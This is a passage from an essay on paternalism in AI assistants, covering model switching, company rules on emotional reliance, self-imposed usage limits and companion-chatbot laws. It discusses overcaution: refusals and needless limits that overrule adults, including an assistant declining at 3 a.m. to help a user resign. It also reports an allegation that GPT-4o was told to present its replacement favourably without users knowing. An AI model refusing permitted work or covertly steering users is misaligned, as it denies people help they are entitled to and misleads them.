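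A soft paternalist could defend the switch for someone in a crisis, whose judgment may be impaired. But most emotional conversations are not crises. If ten in every 1,000 involve a person in danger, switching all 1,000 overrules 990 people to protect ten. That may well be worth it if the danger is suicide and the other 990 just have a duller conversation, but it is still paternalistic toward them.

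The movement also alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive, safe and beneficial. If it did, people who asked the assistant about the change heard the company's opinion without knowing it. Critics of nudging object to this kind of hidden influence.

### What the companies' own rules say

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about "things within their own life and purview". Claude can object to the way someone wants to fix their code, but it should then try to do it their way. In it, Amanda Askell and colleagues describe paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful and treat excessive caution as a real drawback. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude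 to be "good"* (2026), Askell says that we like people "looking out for us without being paternalistic".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. Users can override many of its defaults, but not its "root-level" rules. The October 2025 version has a root-level rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, so even an adult who wants that kind of companion can't turn the rule off.

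The two documents handle reliance differently. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether a particular person would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. This can suit the individual, but they may not know that Claude is making this judgment. A fixed rule is easier to predict and dispute, but it treats contented and isolated users the same.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that responses should serve the user's benefit and not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The policy sensibly doesn't condemn long sessions in themselves, but somebody still has to decide which time was beneficial.

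### Limits that people set for themselves

A company can avoid some of these judgments by letting users restrict themselves. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a randomly chosen group of them a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Although people in this group were neither required nor paid to set limits, 78% of them set limits tight enough to restrict their use. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced the time people spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

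Allcott and colleagues also fitted a model to their results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In the terms of Kleinberg's model, the participants' reflective selves wanted shorter sessions than their impulsive selves chose, and most participants used a way to enforce that preference when offered one.

Limits on users' choices are not paternalistic if the users have consented to them. When Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, they respected his wishes by leaving him tied up.

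The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use and may have worried about theirs more than most people do. The estimate of 31% also doesn't apply to assistants, which usually wait for the user to type. But a company could run a similar experiment by offering a random group of users an optional limit, such as no chatting after midnight. If many people used the limit, the company would learn that they wanted to use the assistant less, without deciding this for them. In Allcott's experiment, about a fifth of people set no limit that restricted them, which is a reason to keep such limits optional.

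### Laws on companion chatbots

Governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. The table compares two American state laws with a Chinese proposal.

| Rules | For all users | Extra protection for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Reminders at the start and every three hours that the companion isn't human; a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts | None |
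| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A notice that the companion is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts | Reminders every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit content |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use; intervention when users show signs of addiction | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |

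Both American laws leave adults free to talk to a companion for as long as they like. A soft paternalist would accept reminding an adult that the companion isn't human, because this corrects a possible mistake of fact. The Chinese draft is more paternalistic toward adults because the provider would have to decide who is addicted and step in.

California's legislature also considered regulating engagement more directly. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted reward patterns that encourage heavy use, but the final law does not. A separate bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms, including putting validation ahead of factual accuracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to a total ban for minors.

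Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability. A ban on deception protects adults without overriding choices they made knowingly.

Stricter rules for minors require companies to know who is a minor, and mistakes affect adults too. OpenAI now predicts which users are under 18 in most markets. If such a system checked 900 adults and 100 minors, caught 90 of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would restrict 135 people, and 45 of them, or a third, would be adults. Giving those adults an easy way to prove their age would reduce the paternalism, although they would have to give up some privacy.

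### When the charge is strong and when it is weak

The charge of paternalism is strongest when informed adults can check what they are getting and their choices mainly affect themselves. A novelist who prefers an older model's prose can compare it with the new model's, and nobody else suffers if she chooses badly. A company may retire the older model because it costs too much to run, but it would have little excuse for retiring it for her own good.

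Flattering personal advice is a harder case. Some of the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic assistant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues may have wanted comfort and known they were getting it. Others may have thought the assistant was impartial. Those people didn't choose flattery, so a company that makes the assistant candid gives them what they thought they already had. Telling users that an assistant tends to agree with them would help separate the two groups, and those who wanted comfort could keep it.

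The charge of paternalism is also weak when a choice harms someone else. An assistant that declines to write a cruel message to a former partner protects the recipient, which Mill's principle allows. The sister also has an interest in the advice her brother gets, though he remains free to decide whether to phone her.

Mill exempted children from his principle, and most people would let a parent or a company restrict a 10-year-old's use of an AI companion. The case for restriction weakens as a teenager approaches adulthood. An adult's impaired judgment justifies interference only while the impairment lasts, as with the man at the bridge. An assistant that refuses at 3 a.m. to help a sleepless, frantic user resign should be willing to help the next afternoon if the user has slept and still wants to leave.

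Limits that users endorse are not paternalistic as long as users can later change their minds. If someone has blocked late-night chats and asks to lift the block, a company could wait until the next day to lift it. The delay would outlast most impulses without binding anyone to a decision they no longer agree with.
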